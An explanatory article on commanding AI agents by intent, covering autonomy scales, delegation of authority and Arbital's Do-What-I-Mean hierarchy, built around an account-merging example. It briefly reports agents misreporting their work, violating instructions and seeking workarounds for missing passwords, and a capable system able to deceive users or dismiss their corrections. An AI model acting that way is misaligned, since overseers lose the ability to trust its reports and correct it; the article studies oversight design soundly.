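# Commanding autonomous systems by intent: levels of autonomy, the human role and the reliability required

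## What it means to command a system by intent

Commanding a system by intent means stating the desired outcome and letting the system choose the steps. People have always directed one another this way. A manager, for example, asks for the accounts by Monday without dictating each entry. Most machines needed more explicit orders, but AI systems that work from ordinary language have now made it common to give a machine a goal and wait for the result.

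An operator can command the same Mars rover by specifying a motion, a procedure or a goal. To command a motion, the operator tells the rover to roll forward two metres and then turn ten degrees to the left. To command a procedure, the operator sends a list of waypoints for it to visit in order. To command a goal, the operator names a rock and leaves the rover to find its own way there.

NASA has long mixed these styles on the same vehicles. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, 2007) describes how the mission chose between "directed" drives, which people planned, and drives on which the rover adapted its route to the terrain. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover still followed a procedure, but a generative AI model had produced the waypoints, a task NASA says human planners usually do by hand.

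*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive AI systems, sorts user requests along the same lines. A "motor" intent specifies movements, clicks or keystrokes. A "proximal" intent names a concrete operation, which largely determines how the result is reached. A "distal" intent, the kind expressed by an intent-level command, specifies an end state and leaves open how to reach it.

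### What the words leave out

Suppose a user, the person who gives the command, tells an agent, "Merge the duplicate customer accounts before Friday." An agent here is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the word even among the leading companies. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools.

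The user wants much more than those seven words convey. The merge should preserve both accounts' order histories and should not trigger emails to customers. The agent should keep a backup so that someone can restore the old records. It should not merge accounts that might belong to different people, such as a father and son who share a name and an address. Few people would think to write all this down, and an experienced colleague would not need them to.

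Intent is the outcome the user wants from a command, including any constraints the user left unstated. Ram and colleagues define it more formally as the condition that a user's desire or intention places on what the system is to bring about. Under either definition, the sentence the user typed is only evidence of the intent.

Ram and colleagues classify gaps in the evidence by what the user has in mind about the missing detail. A detail is "underconstrained" if the user does not care about it, such as the order in which the agent works through the accounts, so any reasonable choice will do. It is "underexpressed" if the user has a definite answer but has not given it, as with the emails. It is "indeterminate" if the user has no answer yet. For example, the user may have no rule for what makes a match doubtful and would form one only after seeing a few awkward pairs. An agent that is better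 at guessing does not help in this case, because there is no answer yet to guess.

In *Intent by Discovery*, an essay on interface design, Nielsen argues that a usable intent needs a "delegation boundary", a limit on what the system may do, as well as an outcome and constraints. In the essay's example, a request to plan a trip to Chicago is underspecified until it is clear what the budget is, which meetings cannot move, and whether the system may buy tickets or only prepare options.

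That boundary is a matter of authority, meaning what a system may decide or do without approval. Capability is what the system is able to do, with or without permission. An agent with access to the company's mail server can write to every customer, even if the user never authorised it to write to one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a deliberate choice. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple, well-defined work. Nobody therefore has to let a more capable model act alone, and there are many intermediate levels to choose from (one well-known scale has ten levels in total).

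Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that handing over a task also transfers responsibility, and they want stricter safeguards on the transfer where the effects can't be undone. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending one or deleting a database is not. By that standard, the backup is the most valuable of the four unstated constraints because it lets the user reverse a bad merge, though it can't recall a sent email.

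### The user as supervisor

Engineers worked with this arrangement in power plants, aircraft and spacecraft decades before language models. They called it supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer runs the process. The name comes from an analogy with human staff, described in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984). A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize what happened for the supervisor.

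Sheridan and Hennessy give the term a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by sensing the effects of its actions and responding to them without waiting for the person. In the broad sense, it need only turn the operator's command into detailed actions, even with no immediate feedback. An agent that inspects each merged account and repairs the faulty ones fits the strict sense, while one that writes a merging script and runs it once without checking the results fits only the broad sense. The user may not be able to tell which kind of agent is at work, because they see the process only through the computer.

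The supervisor's work is a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Sheridan's *Automation* lists diagnosing problems as a separate function. In the customer accounts example, typing the command is the smallest part of the user's work. The user also decides that the database needs cleaning, glances at the progress, halts the job if customers start calling to complain, and remembers to mention emails next time.

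Nielsen describes the same change of role, from operator to supervisor, for everyday software, and calls the move to intent-based interfaces the first major shift in 60 years. That is fair for people who write documents and book travel, but power plant operators were already familiar with the supervisory role. The main novelty is the range of commands. Ram and colleagues note that earlier systems for inferring what a user wanted matched the request against a fixed set of plans or actions, whereas current ones accept goals for which nobody wrote a plan in advance. Unlike the designer of a power plant, the designer of a general-purpose agent does not know even roughly what users will ask of it.

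### From intent to checked result

Commanding a system by intent involves a chain of steps from forming a wish to checking the result. The design researcher Donald Norman described a difficulty at each end of this chain. The "gulf of execution" lies between what a person intends and the actions a system offers, and the "gulf of evaluation" lies between what the system has done and what the person can tell about it. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) adapts this scheme to AI. It divides the gulf of execution into a specification gulf (telling the system what one wants) and a process gulf (controlling how the system does it). It replaces the gulf of evaluation with a validation gulf, the difficulty of verifying and understanding the output. *Making Abstraction Concrete* (2026) assigns both forming the intent and evaluating the result to the user, so these two jobs remain even when the system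 does everything in between.

Laid out in full, the chain has six links, and the customer accounts can go wrong at any of them.

| Link | What happens | A failure at this link alone |
|---|---|---|
| Forming | The user settles on an outcome | The user has forgotten that some customers keep separate home and business accounts on purpose |
| Expressing | The user puts the intent into a command | The user never mentions emails |
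| Interpreting | The system works out what the command asks for | The agent counts any two accounts with the same surname and postcode as duplicates |
| Planning | The system chooses the steps | The plan deletes the second account before copying its orders |
| Acting | The system carries out the steps | The plan is sound, but the agent skips the backup |
| Checking | The user, with or without the system's help, compares the result with the intent | The agent reports that every merge succeeded, and the user does not find the forty that failed |

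Users' complaints suggest that the links on the system's side fail separately. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out accounts of agents that departed from what their users expected, excluding cases in which the agent lacked the ability to do the task. In 13.0% of the 6,623 failures they found, the agent violated an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 1.8% it made a plan the user had not expected, such as a needlessly complicated one, and in 10.3% it misreported what it had done.

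About 65% of the posts that described a failure described only one kind. That figure is probably somewhat high, because the language model missed about a third of the failures in a test against human readers, and some of those may be in posts counted as describing only one kind. The percentages are shares of complaints, not rates of failure. When Mittal and colleagues showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users, how often those users had met each failure was unrelated to its ranking on Reddit.

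Tasks differ in how hard their results are to check. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a machine can check, with open-ended research, where checking takes expensive human labour. Merging customer accounts falls between the two. A short program can confirm that the number of orders is the same before and after the merge, but someone who knows the customers has to judge whether two merged accounts belonged to one person.

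### Genies, sovereigns and tasks

Alignment theorists, who study how to build AI systems that do what people want, came to the same arrangement by thinking about machines far more capable than people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a genie from a sovereign. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. A command to merge the duplicate accounts would suit a genie, while a standing order to keep the customers happy, with no end date or further instructions, would call for a sovereign.

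Bostrom hoped for a genie that would obey the intentions behind a command rather than its exact words, and suggested that it might describe what it was going to do before doing it. He also saw little difference between a genie and a sovereign, a system that pursues broad goals without waiting for commands, since either could more or less emulate the other. They represent different approaches to keeping control, and the genie's has drawbacks. Somebody has to be there to give instructions and consent, and a genie that needs consent often may work too slowly to compete with systems that need none. According to the guide, a preview may also be of limited help. A genie has to summarise any large plan, and the summary protects the user only if the genie already suspects which details the user would mind. For example, an agent that doesn't realise certain emails matter to the user will leave them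 out of its preview.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, treats the genie as a design goal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad abilities comparable to or beyond a human's. A task-directed AGI would follow a series of human orders, each of which it could complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. For example, if asked to paint one car pink, it would do so and then stop.

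Arbital gives several reasons why such a system might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its user questions before and during the task. Its builders can limit its power to what the task requires. The task has an end and is bounded in space and time. Describing one safe task, even curing cancer without killing patients, may also be simpler than describing everything people value. But Arbital cautions that questions help only if the system recognises ambiguity, and that a task ends only if the system does not keep counting more effort as more success. It expects the problem to shrink from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The design also has a moral drawback, because people who can order whatever they like face temptation every time they use the system, whereas the makers of a sovereign face it chiefly while building it.

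In the discussion beneath the entry, one critic doubts that the task-directed design is much safer. The critic argues that a genie would need a person for every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The critic also doubts that a machine could carry out instructions well unless it could predict its users about equally well, in which case it could predict most of their answers instead of asking. The reply is that a machine can avoid needless side effects, and show the large ones to a person, without being able to predict everything that person would count as harm. This seems right for narrow commands. For example, an agent can recognize that merging records does not require a mass email without understanding customer relations. But the critic's point about human effort becomes stronger as commands get broader and involve more decisions.

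*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines a system as intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants it to do. The definition covers the system's motive, not its competence, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes the user likes them is still aligned.

An intent-aligned agent could therefore still lose the order histories on Thursday night, while its user is asleep. How does the human role change when a person supplies only the goal? How reliable must execution be before anyone can safely give such a command?

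## How levels of autonomy divide authority between person and system

Whether the agent should have woken its user on Thursday night depends on how much authority it had. It may have needed approval before deleting any record, or it may have been allowed to delete whatever it judged redundant and report in the morning. Engineers and AI researchers describe such arrangements with scales of autonomy, which run from full human control to a system that acts alone. Earlier writers usually called them levels of automation. Many of these scales combine the breadth of the command with the system's authority while carrying it out, though a user can set the two separately.

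### Ten levels for a single decision

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a response to the tendency at the time to think of a system as either automated or not. The table gives the ten levels in the condensed form that later authors usually print, using two customer accounts that look like duplicates as the example.

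| Level | What the computer does | One pair of similar accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The user finds the pair and merges it by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every way to merge, link or keep the accounts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It offers "merge" or "leave alone" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends merging |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It merges after the user clicks "yes" |
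| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | It merges in an hour unless the user objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It merges and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It merges and explains if the user enquires |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It merges and reports only what it thinks worth reporting |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It merges, and the user has no say |

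The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a sleeping user. At level 5 nothing happens until the user replies, but at level 6 the merge goes ahead when the hour is up, even without a reply. From level 7 upwards the computer never waits, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the user finds out afterwards.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reports that the condensed list leaves out much of the original table in the 1978 report. That table ran to three pages and set the person's functions beside the computer's, with arrows to show which depended on which. Its title also restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". Cleaning up a customer database involves thousands of such steps, and an agent might take the obvious ones at level 7 and the doubtful ones at level 5. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

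### Separate levels for separate stages

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage gets its own level of autonomy, so a system is described by four levels instead of one.

Two agents for the customer accounts could well have the same overall level of autonomy and still fail differently. The first collects every record, scores every pair for similarity, lets the user pick which pairs to merge, and then carries out the merges. Its levels are high, high, low and high. The second works from a spreadsheet that the user has exported, decides which entries are duplicates, and gives the user a list to merge by hand. Its levels are low, high, high and low. The first agent cannot merge a father with his son unless the user picks that pair, while the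 second can put them on a list that the user works through without much thought.

The person may have less control than a low level of autonomy at the decision stage suggests. Johnson and colleagues point out that if the computer filters the options and the person cannot find out what it removed, it is no longer clear who holds the power, even though fetching options seems a lesser job than choosing among them. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, an analysis from the US National Defense University, describes the same effect in military intelligence work, where software can narrow the choices officers perceive before any officer begins a review.

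### Who drives when the car cannot

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, which the US road safety regulator has adopted. At level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. At level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At level 2 it does both, but the driver still watches the road and must correct mistakes immediately. At level 3 the car watches the road as well, within stated conditions such as motorway traffic in good weather, and a person must take over when the car requests it. At level 4, still within stated conditions, nobody needs to be ready to take over. If a sensor fails or fog comes down, the car brings itself to a safe state, for example by pulling over. Level 5 removes the restriction to stated conditions.

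A level 3 car and a level 4 car might drive the same motorway equally well, but they differ in who responds when the car reaches its limits, a role SAE calls the fallback. In a level 3 car, the person is the fallback and may stop watching the road but has to stay awake and able to drive (how well people manage this is an empirical question). In a level 4 car, the car is its own fallback, so the person can sleep.

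Software agents raise the same issue when nobody is there to answer them. Suppose an agent is merging accounts overnight and has copied half the orders out of one when the database starts rejecting its changes. An agent built like a level 3 car would stop and message the user, leaving the half-finished merge in the live database until morning. One built like a level 4 car would restore the accounts from the backup. Only the second is suitable for overnight work, even if both are equally good at merging.

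Drivers are often unsure what their cars can do, so *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* proposes telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". Level 3 fits this division badly because the occupant is riding but may have to start driving at short notice. Lassiter and Bent describe similar confusion about AI agents. They cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some also hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling".

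### Five roles for the user of an agent

Feng and colleagues define levels of autonomy for AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A user can tell an agent at any of these levels to merge the duplicate accounts, but each level gives the user a different chance of stopping the unwanted emails to customers.

As an **operator**, the user plans the work. They decide to start with shared postcodes and open the records themselves. The agent may suggest a search or offer to complete a merge, but it acts only if the user accepts. The user will probably notice the email option, because they are working in the program that sends the emails.

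As a **collaborator**, the user edits the plan the agent drafts and can strike out a step such as "notify customers". The two divide the accounts between them. The agent might take the exact matches while the user handles families who share an address. The user can see what the agent is doing and take over any part of it.

As a **consultant**, the user gives advice while the agent runs the project. The agent might ask whether some customers keep separate home and business accounts on purpose. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over or edit the work directly. The emails stay unsent if the agent asks about them or if the user sees them in the plan.

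As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it needs a password, cannot get past an obstacle, or is about to do something consequential. The agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments. It would ask a consultant what should count as a match, but it would tell an approver that it has settled on identical email addresses and ask for confirmation. It asks before sending emails only if sending emails is on the list of actions that need approval.

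As an **observer**, the user gets a log of the agent's activity and an emergency off-switch. If the agent lacks a password, it looks for a workaround. The user can shut the agent down but can't tell it to continue without sending the emails, and may learn about them from the log only after the agent has sent them.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents confined to a simulation or another closed environment, and for work so complex that a user's interventions would introduce more errors than they removed. They also caution that, at the approver level, users who have little involvement in a project may approve whatever they are shown, and an agent may fail to identify which of its actions are consequential.

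Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design choice. To support this, they describe how one agent, with a fixed model, tools and working environment, would handle the same research request at all five levels. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

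The claim is correct but incomplete, because less autonomy can require more of certain skills. A good consultant-level agent has to identify what its user is well placed to answer and when to ask, which an observer-level agent never needs to do. Developers can freely choose a lower level, but that doesn't guarantee the agent will work well at it.

### Certificates for autonomy

If developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, they can also commit to a limit on it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications and environment. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level. The body would run its own private tests,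 then issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent were given a new tool or moved to a new environment. For example, an agent that had merged accounts only in a test copy of a database would need a new certificate before it worked on the live one.

With these certificates, evaluators could focus on long-term planning in agents certified for the two highest levels, and on how agents seek feedback at the collaborator and consultant levels. Developers of multi-agent systems could also see which agents would work together. A group of operator-level agents would all wait for instructions, while a group of observer-level agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit them. But a certificate alone would give little information about how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn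 money after one simple approval carries risks close to those of an agent that needs no approval.

The proposed test for assigning a level first runs the agent without a user. If the agent reaches a set success rate on its tasks, it counts as observer-level. If not, a stand-in user gives approvals, then advice, then closer help until the agent passes, and the amount of help determines the level. The level therefore depends partly on the agent's capability. A weak agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round, so it would not count as observer-level, even though its user has no say in what it does. To warn people about unsupervised agents, a certifier would have to measure how often an agent acts without consent, whether or not it succeeds.

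### Capability and permission on two scales

Two other frameworks rate capability and autonomy on separate scales and then relate them. One of them, *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023), rates an AI system's performance against that of skilled adults and describes six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. (Here the consultant is an AI system that a person calls on, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is a person whom the agent calls on.) In this framework, greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but a lower level may still be the best choice for a given task.

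Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the same idea into a procedure for ExxonMobil, where they work. Reviewers rate what an agent can do, from C1 to C5. This rating sets an upper limit on what the company may allow the agent to do, from A1 to A5. The reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who would be accountable, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the application.

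At A1 an agent performs a single task when a person calls it, and at A2 it only gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it, or some means of limiting the damage. At A4 people set the goal and the constraints but do not approve individual steps, some of which may be irreversible. At A5 people set only policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. They count a coding agent's changes as reversible if the agent saves them to a version-controlled repository, but they do not count commands to a chemical plant as reversible. By the same reasoning, an agent at A3 could merge customer accounts without approval for each merge if there is a working backup, but it would need approval to email the customers.

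Zheng and colleagues agree with Feng and colleagues that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope. But the ceiling in Zheng's table restricts a C1 system to A1, where it acts only when someone calls it. A thermostat has almost no capability, yet it switches the heating on and off on its own. It doesn't fit the scheme because each step from A1 to A5 also widens the scope of the work, from one local task to the affairs of a whole organisation.

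### Broad commands and broad authority

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), written for the US Air Force, offers a way to separate these. It builds on Miller's earlier work with Parasuraman and describes handing over a task along three dimensions.

Abstraction is how high-level the task is. "Get me to LAX on Monday" is more abstract than an order to book a non-stop flight through a particular website, with a car and a hotel. Two travel assistants given the same task can still differ in authority if one submits every decision for review and the other hands over a complete itinerary with tickets. The remaining dimension, which Miller calls aggregation, is the resources the subordinate controls. An assistant who can spend $5,000 of the company's money has more autonomy than one who must ask about anything over $100.

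Leaving resources aside, a user can combine either kind of command with either degree of authority.

| | Little authority: the agent proposes, the user approves | Much authority: the agent acts, then reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow command:** "Merge account 4127 into account 3980" | The agent shows the combined record and waits for a yes | The agent merges the two accounts and confirms that it has done so |
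| **Broad command:** "Clean up the customer database" | The agent works out what needs cleaning and submits each change for approval | The agent decides what counts as a problem, fixes it and reports on Friday |

Much ordinary software belongs in the top right cell. The user picks the exact operation and the program performs it without checking back, so the damage from a mistake is usually limited to what the user named. Single scales tend to obscure the bottom left cell, where the user gives an intent-level command and leaves the whole plan to an agent but still insists on seeing every change before it takes effect. In the bottom right cell, the agent's misreadings of the command reach the live database before anyone sees them.

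The scales above cover different parts of this table. Sheridan and Verplank's levels run along the top row because they apply to one decision at a time. SAE's levels also run along that row, since a person still chooses the destination even at level 5. The A1 to A5 scale runs roughly along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The five user roles do too, because an operator gives the agent small jobs and keeps control of them, while an observer hands over a whole project and every decision in it. "More autonomous" can therefore mean either that a system accepts broader goals or that it asks permission less often.

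Miller cautions that the dimensions are "not entirely independent". Delegating a task saves the user no effort unless the agent also gets some authority, and the broader the command, the more effort it takes to withhold authority. If cleaning up the database involves 2,000 changes and the user spends thirty seconds on each, approving them all takes nearly 17 hours. The user could approve the plan instead, but the agent would then make every decision the plan doesn't mention. Users can therefore give broad commands while granting little authority, but this takes a lot of their time, so they will feel some pressure to grant more.

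Miller proposes letting authority vary within a task, using seven grades. With *full* authority the subordinate acts and need not report. With *inform* it acts and reports, and with *override* it acts unless the supervisor steps in. With *approval* it must wait for consent. With *recommend* it proposes a plan, but the supervisor decides what to do and who will do it. With *monitor* it only comments on the supervisor's work, and with *none* the supervisor has not delegated the task. In Miller's example, a system sending a drone to photograph a target might need approval for the take-off, have full authority over the flight, and only recommend how to take the picture. Standing rules can also cap the grade for certain actions, for example by requiring human approval before any release of weapons.

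The same method suits the customer accounts. The user could give the agent full authority to read records, inform authority to merge exact matches, approval authority to merge the accounts of people who share a surname and address, and no authority over email. The user would then review perhaps fifty doubtful pairs instead of 2,000 changes. This works only if the agent sorts the pairs correctly, or if software outside the agent enforces the limits. Miller acknowledges that a supervisor with override authority may step in too late or make matters worse by stepping in. For example, halting a merge after the agent has deleted an account but before it has moved the orders would make matters worse.

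### What the levels leave out

Johnson and colleagues object to using levels of autonomy as a basis for design. Autonomy, they point out, can mean self-sufficiency (managing without help) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A machine at level 6 of the 1978 scale may be fully self-sufficient, because it can do all of the work, but have no self-direction, because it does none until a person asks. The level number doesn't show either fact. Autonomy also depends on the task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military-funded race, drove a set course on their own but could not have gone out for groceries.

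Their main complaint is that levels hide interdependence, the ways in which a person and a machine rely on each other. Suppose a designer lets the computer find options and then select one without waiting for the person to request a selection. On a scale of levels, this is a step up in autonomy. Johnson and colleagues instead list what each side needs from the other, and their list shows that the person can no longer see the options or steer the selection. For the customer accounts, such a list would record that the agent relies on the user to know which customers keep two accounts on purpose, and that the user relies on the agent to say how confident it is about each match. It would also include "soft" dependencies, which are helpful but not strictly required for the task, such as a warning that the job is running late.

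One reply is that critics expect too much of the levels. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that Sheridan and Verplank's original paper never set out to guide design. That answers criticism of Sheridan and Verplank, but not of the many later authors who used their list to guide design. David Kaber, a human factors researcher, made a fuller defence in the lead paper of a 2018 special issue. The paper concedes much to the critics and, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, lists the objections that some levels should never be used and that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, reports that Kaber still found levels handy, saw no better replacement, and pointed to SAE's adoption of them.

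Other defenders would amend the scheme. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, treats the level of automation as one design choice, along with which functions to automate and when, and allows the level to change during a task.

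Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that refining the levels will help, because the levels predict so little about how people perform in complex work. They examined an earlier analysis of 18 pooled experiments, which had found consistent effects of greater automation. Only four experiments used participants other than students. Among those four, routine performance rose with the degree of automation in one, fell in one, and showed no relation in two. Four studies are too few to settle the matter, but they give designers of aircraft or power plants little reason to rely on the pooled result. Jamieson and Skraaning are also wary of treating SAE's adoption of levels as proof that levels are useful. They note that the SAE driving levels exclude automatic emergency braking, which controls the car's motion at a critical moment.

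The case for levels is strongest where the task is fixed and people mainly need to know who is responsible at a given moment, as with the line between levels 3 and 4 in driving. It is weaker where people can switch a system's many functions on separately. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator on several airlines that had written rigid levels into their policies. The airlines found that pilots combined the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that did not fit an ordered set of levels, and rewrote the policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Similarly, the user of an agent with separate permissions to read, merge, delete and email can combine them in sixteen ways, and in more by attaching conditions to them.

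## How a system works out what a command means

Permissions limit what an agent may do with a pair of accounts, but they do not identify which accounts the user meant. The agent has to work that out from the command and whatever else it knows.

The command "Merge the duplicate customer accounts before Friday" fits an enormous number of outcomes, and the user would be happy with only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose the agent has merged the obvious duplicates and forty doubtful pairs remain. It can merge or leave each pair, which gives 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) possible results, and it could describe any of them as having merged the duplicates. The results also vary in which postal address the agent keeps and whether it tells customers about the change. Adding detail to the command helps only to a point, because each new rule, such as "merge accounts with the same email address", has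 doubtful cases of its own.

### Ambiguity, omission and changed circumstances

A command is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable readings. Suppose an agent is told to merge duplicate accounts, and Anna and Tom Reid, a married couple, have separate accounts with the same email address. The agent should merge their accounts if "duplicate" means two accounts with one email address, as a database administrator might well intend, but not if it means two accounts for one person, as a sales manager might well intend. An agent can often detect ambiguity by checking whether the readings lead to different actions.

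An omission, such as the unmentioned emails, is harder to detect because there are no competing interpretations to compare. The agent has to identify the emails itself, along with loyalty points, tax records and anything else a merge might affect, most of which will not matter.

A command can be clear and complete when the user gives it but stop serving its purpose when circumstances change. Suppose a user tells an agent to merge duplicate customer accounts because the user wants each customer to get one catalogue in Friday's mailing. On Wednesday, the printer collects the address list two days early. If the agent merges the accounts on Thursday, it obeys the command, but customers with two accounts still get two catalogues. Sending the printer a corrected list would help, but an agent that knows only the command has no reason to do so.

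### The Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy

A system with more information about its user can fill more of these gaps. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks systems by how far they model what the user wants or believes. The entry is about AGI, but the levels apply equally well to an agent in an office. Arbital lists most of the risks for the hierarchy as a whole, so linking them to particular levels takes some interpretation.

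At the lowest level, the system has **no understanding of human intentions**. It works only from the task, with no information about the person who set it. If a user asks it to cure a patient's cancer, it may propose a plan that removes the tumour and kills the patient, which somebody then has to veto. The accounts agent might propose deleting every order history. The only protection is the person who checks the plans, so any harm that person misses will happen.

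The next level is **Do What You Don't Know I Dislike**, which means roughly "do whatever you have no reason to think I would dislike". The system has a general model of what people care about, such as health. Its plan for the cancer patient would include sealing the cut blood vessels, although nobody asked for that. The accounts agent would keep the order histories and make a backup, because almost any business would want both. The user still checks the plans but rejects fewer of them. Sensible plans create a new risk, however, because they make the remaining gaps harder to spot. A user may assume the agent has also allowed for the company's peculiarities, such as customers who keep separate home and business accounts.

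At **Do What You Know I Understood**, the system also models the user's beliefs. It compares what the user expects to happen with its own predictions and reports any differences. For example, if every merge automatically sends an email and the user seems unaware of it, the system points this out, even if it can't predict whether the user would mind. This makes plan previews much more useful. But a system that can identify what its user has overlooked is also better equipped to deceive that user if its goals are also flawed.

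A system at **Do What I Know I Mean** has a predictive model of the user's preferences. Arbital's hypothetical example is a system that learns human psychology from large amounts of online writing and guesses why somebody gave an order. Current language models learn from such writing and can do some of this. The accounts agent might read the user's messages about the catalogue, infer the purpose of the merge, and suggest a corrected list for the printer.

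Arbital is mainly concerned about a system that uses this model to come up with plans that nobody fully supervises. Such a system has very complicated goals, which are harder to train and more likely to break. The risk may be smaller if the model only flags problems in plans that a simpler process has produced. Users may also stop checking a system that is nearly always right, and an agent that judges 99% of cases correctly would still get 20 out of 2,000 merges wrong. More speculatively, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a mind that could be mistreated, a problem Arbital calls "mindcrime".

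**Do What I Don't Know I Mean** requires the system to predict how new knowledge would change the user's mind. For example, the system might know of a tax rule that requires the company to keep certain accounts separate until an audit. Arbital recommends that the system warn the user in such cases, and not act on its prediction unless people trust the model a great deal. It also cautions that a very advanced system could expose the user to ideas that are harmful to consider while exploring what might change their mind.

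The highest level is **extrapolated volition**, where the system does what it predicts the user, or everyone, would have ordered if they were as smart as the system and better at weighing arguments. It therefore needs to know how people's values would develop under conditions that nobody has observed. This makes the system harder for the user to correct. At the lower levels, "That isn't what I meant" is strong evidence that the system has misread the command, but at this level the system can attribute the objection to the user's ignorance, and the user has no obvious way to prove the system wrong.

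The accounts agent needs only the lower half of the hierarchy to protect the order histories, but coping with the printer requires knowing the purpose of the merge. The agent could infer that purpose from a model of the user, or the user could state it, as armies do.

### Commander's intent

A military plan may fail when the officer who wrote it is out of reach. US Army orders therefore include the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that define the end state. Subordinates can change the plan as long as the new one still supports the intent. The army calls this "disciplined initiative". *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) reviewed the use of commander's intent for the US Army Research Laboratory to see what it implies for robots. Holder regards the ability to adapt a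 plan as the difference between understanding an intent and just following commands.

For the customer accounts, the purpose might be for each customer to receive one catalogue on Friday. The key tasks would be to combine accounts that belong to the same person and to preserve their orders. In the end state, each person would have one account, every old record would be recoverable, and no customer would have received an email. An agent given this statement could work out that, once the printer has the old list, merging the accounts no longer achieves the purpose.

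Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods studied how well such statements guide people. According to Holder, Shattuck had battalion commanders write orders that included their intent, and their company commanders used these to write their own orders. Four active-duty battalions took part (two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry), each with four company commanders. The exercise took place in garrison and used a realistic scenario in which the battalion had to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack.

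An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, events prevented the companies from completing their missions, although they could still achieve the battalion commander's wider aims. In the other, the companies had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do. The company commanders, who had not heard these answers, said what they would do, and the battalion commanders judged whether the responses matched their intent.

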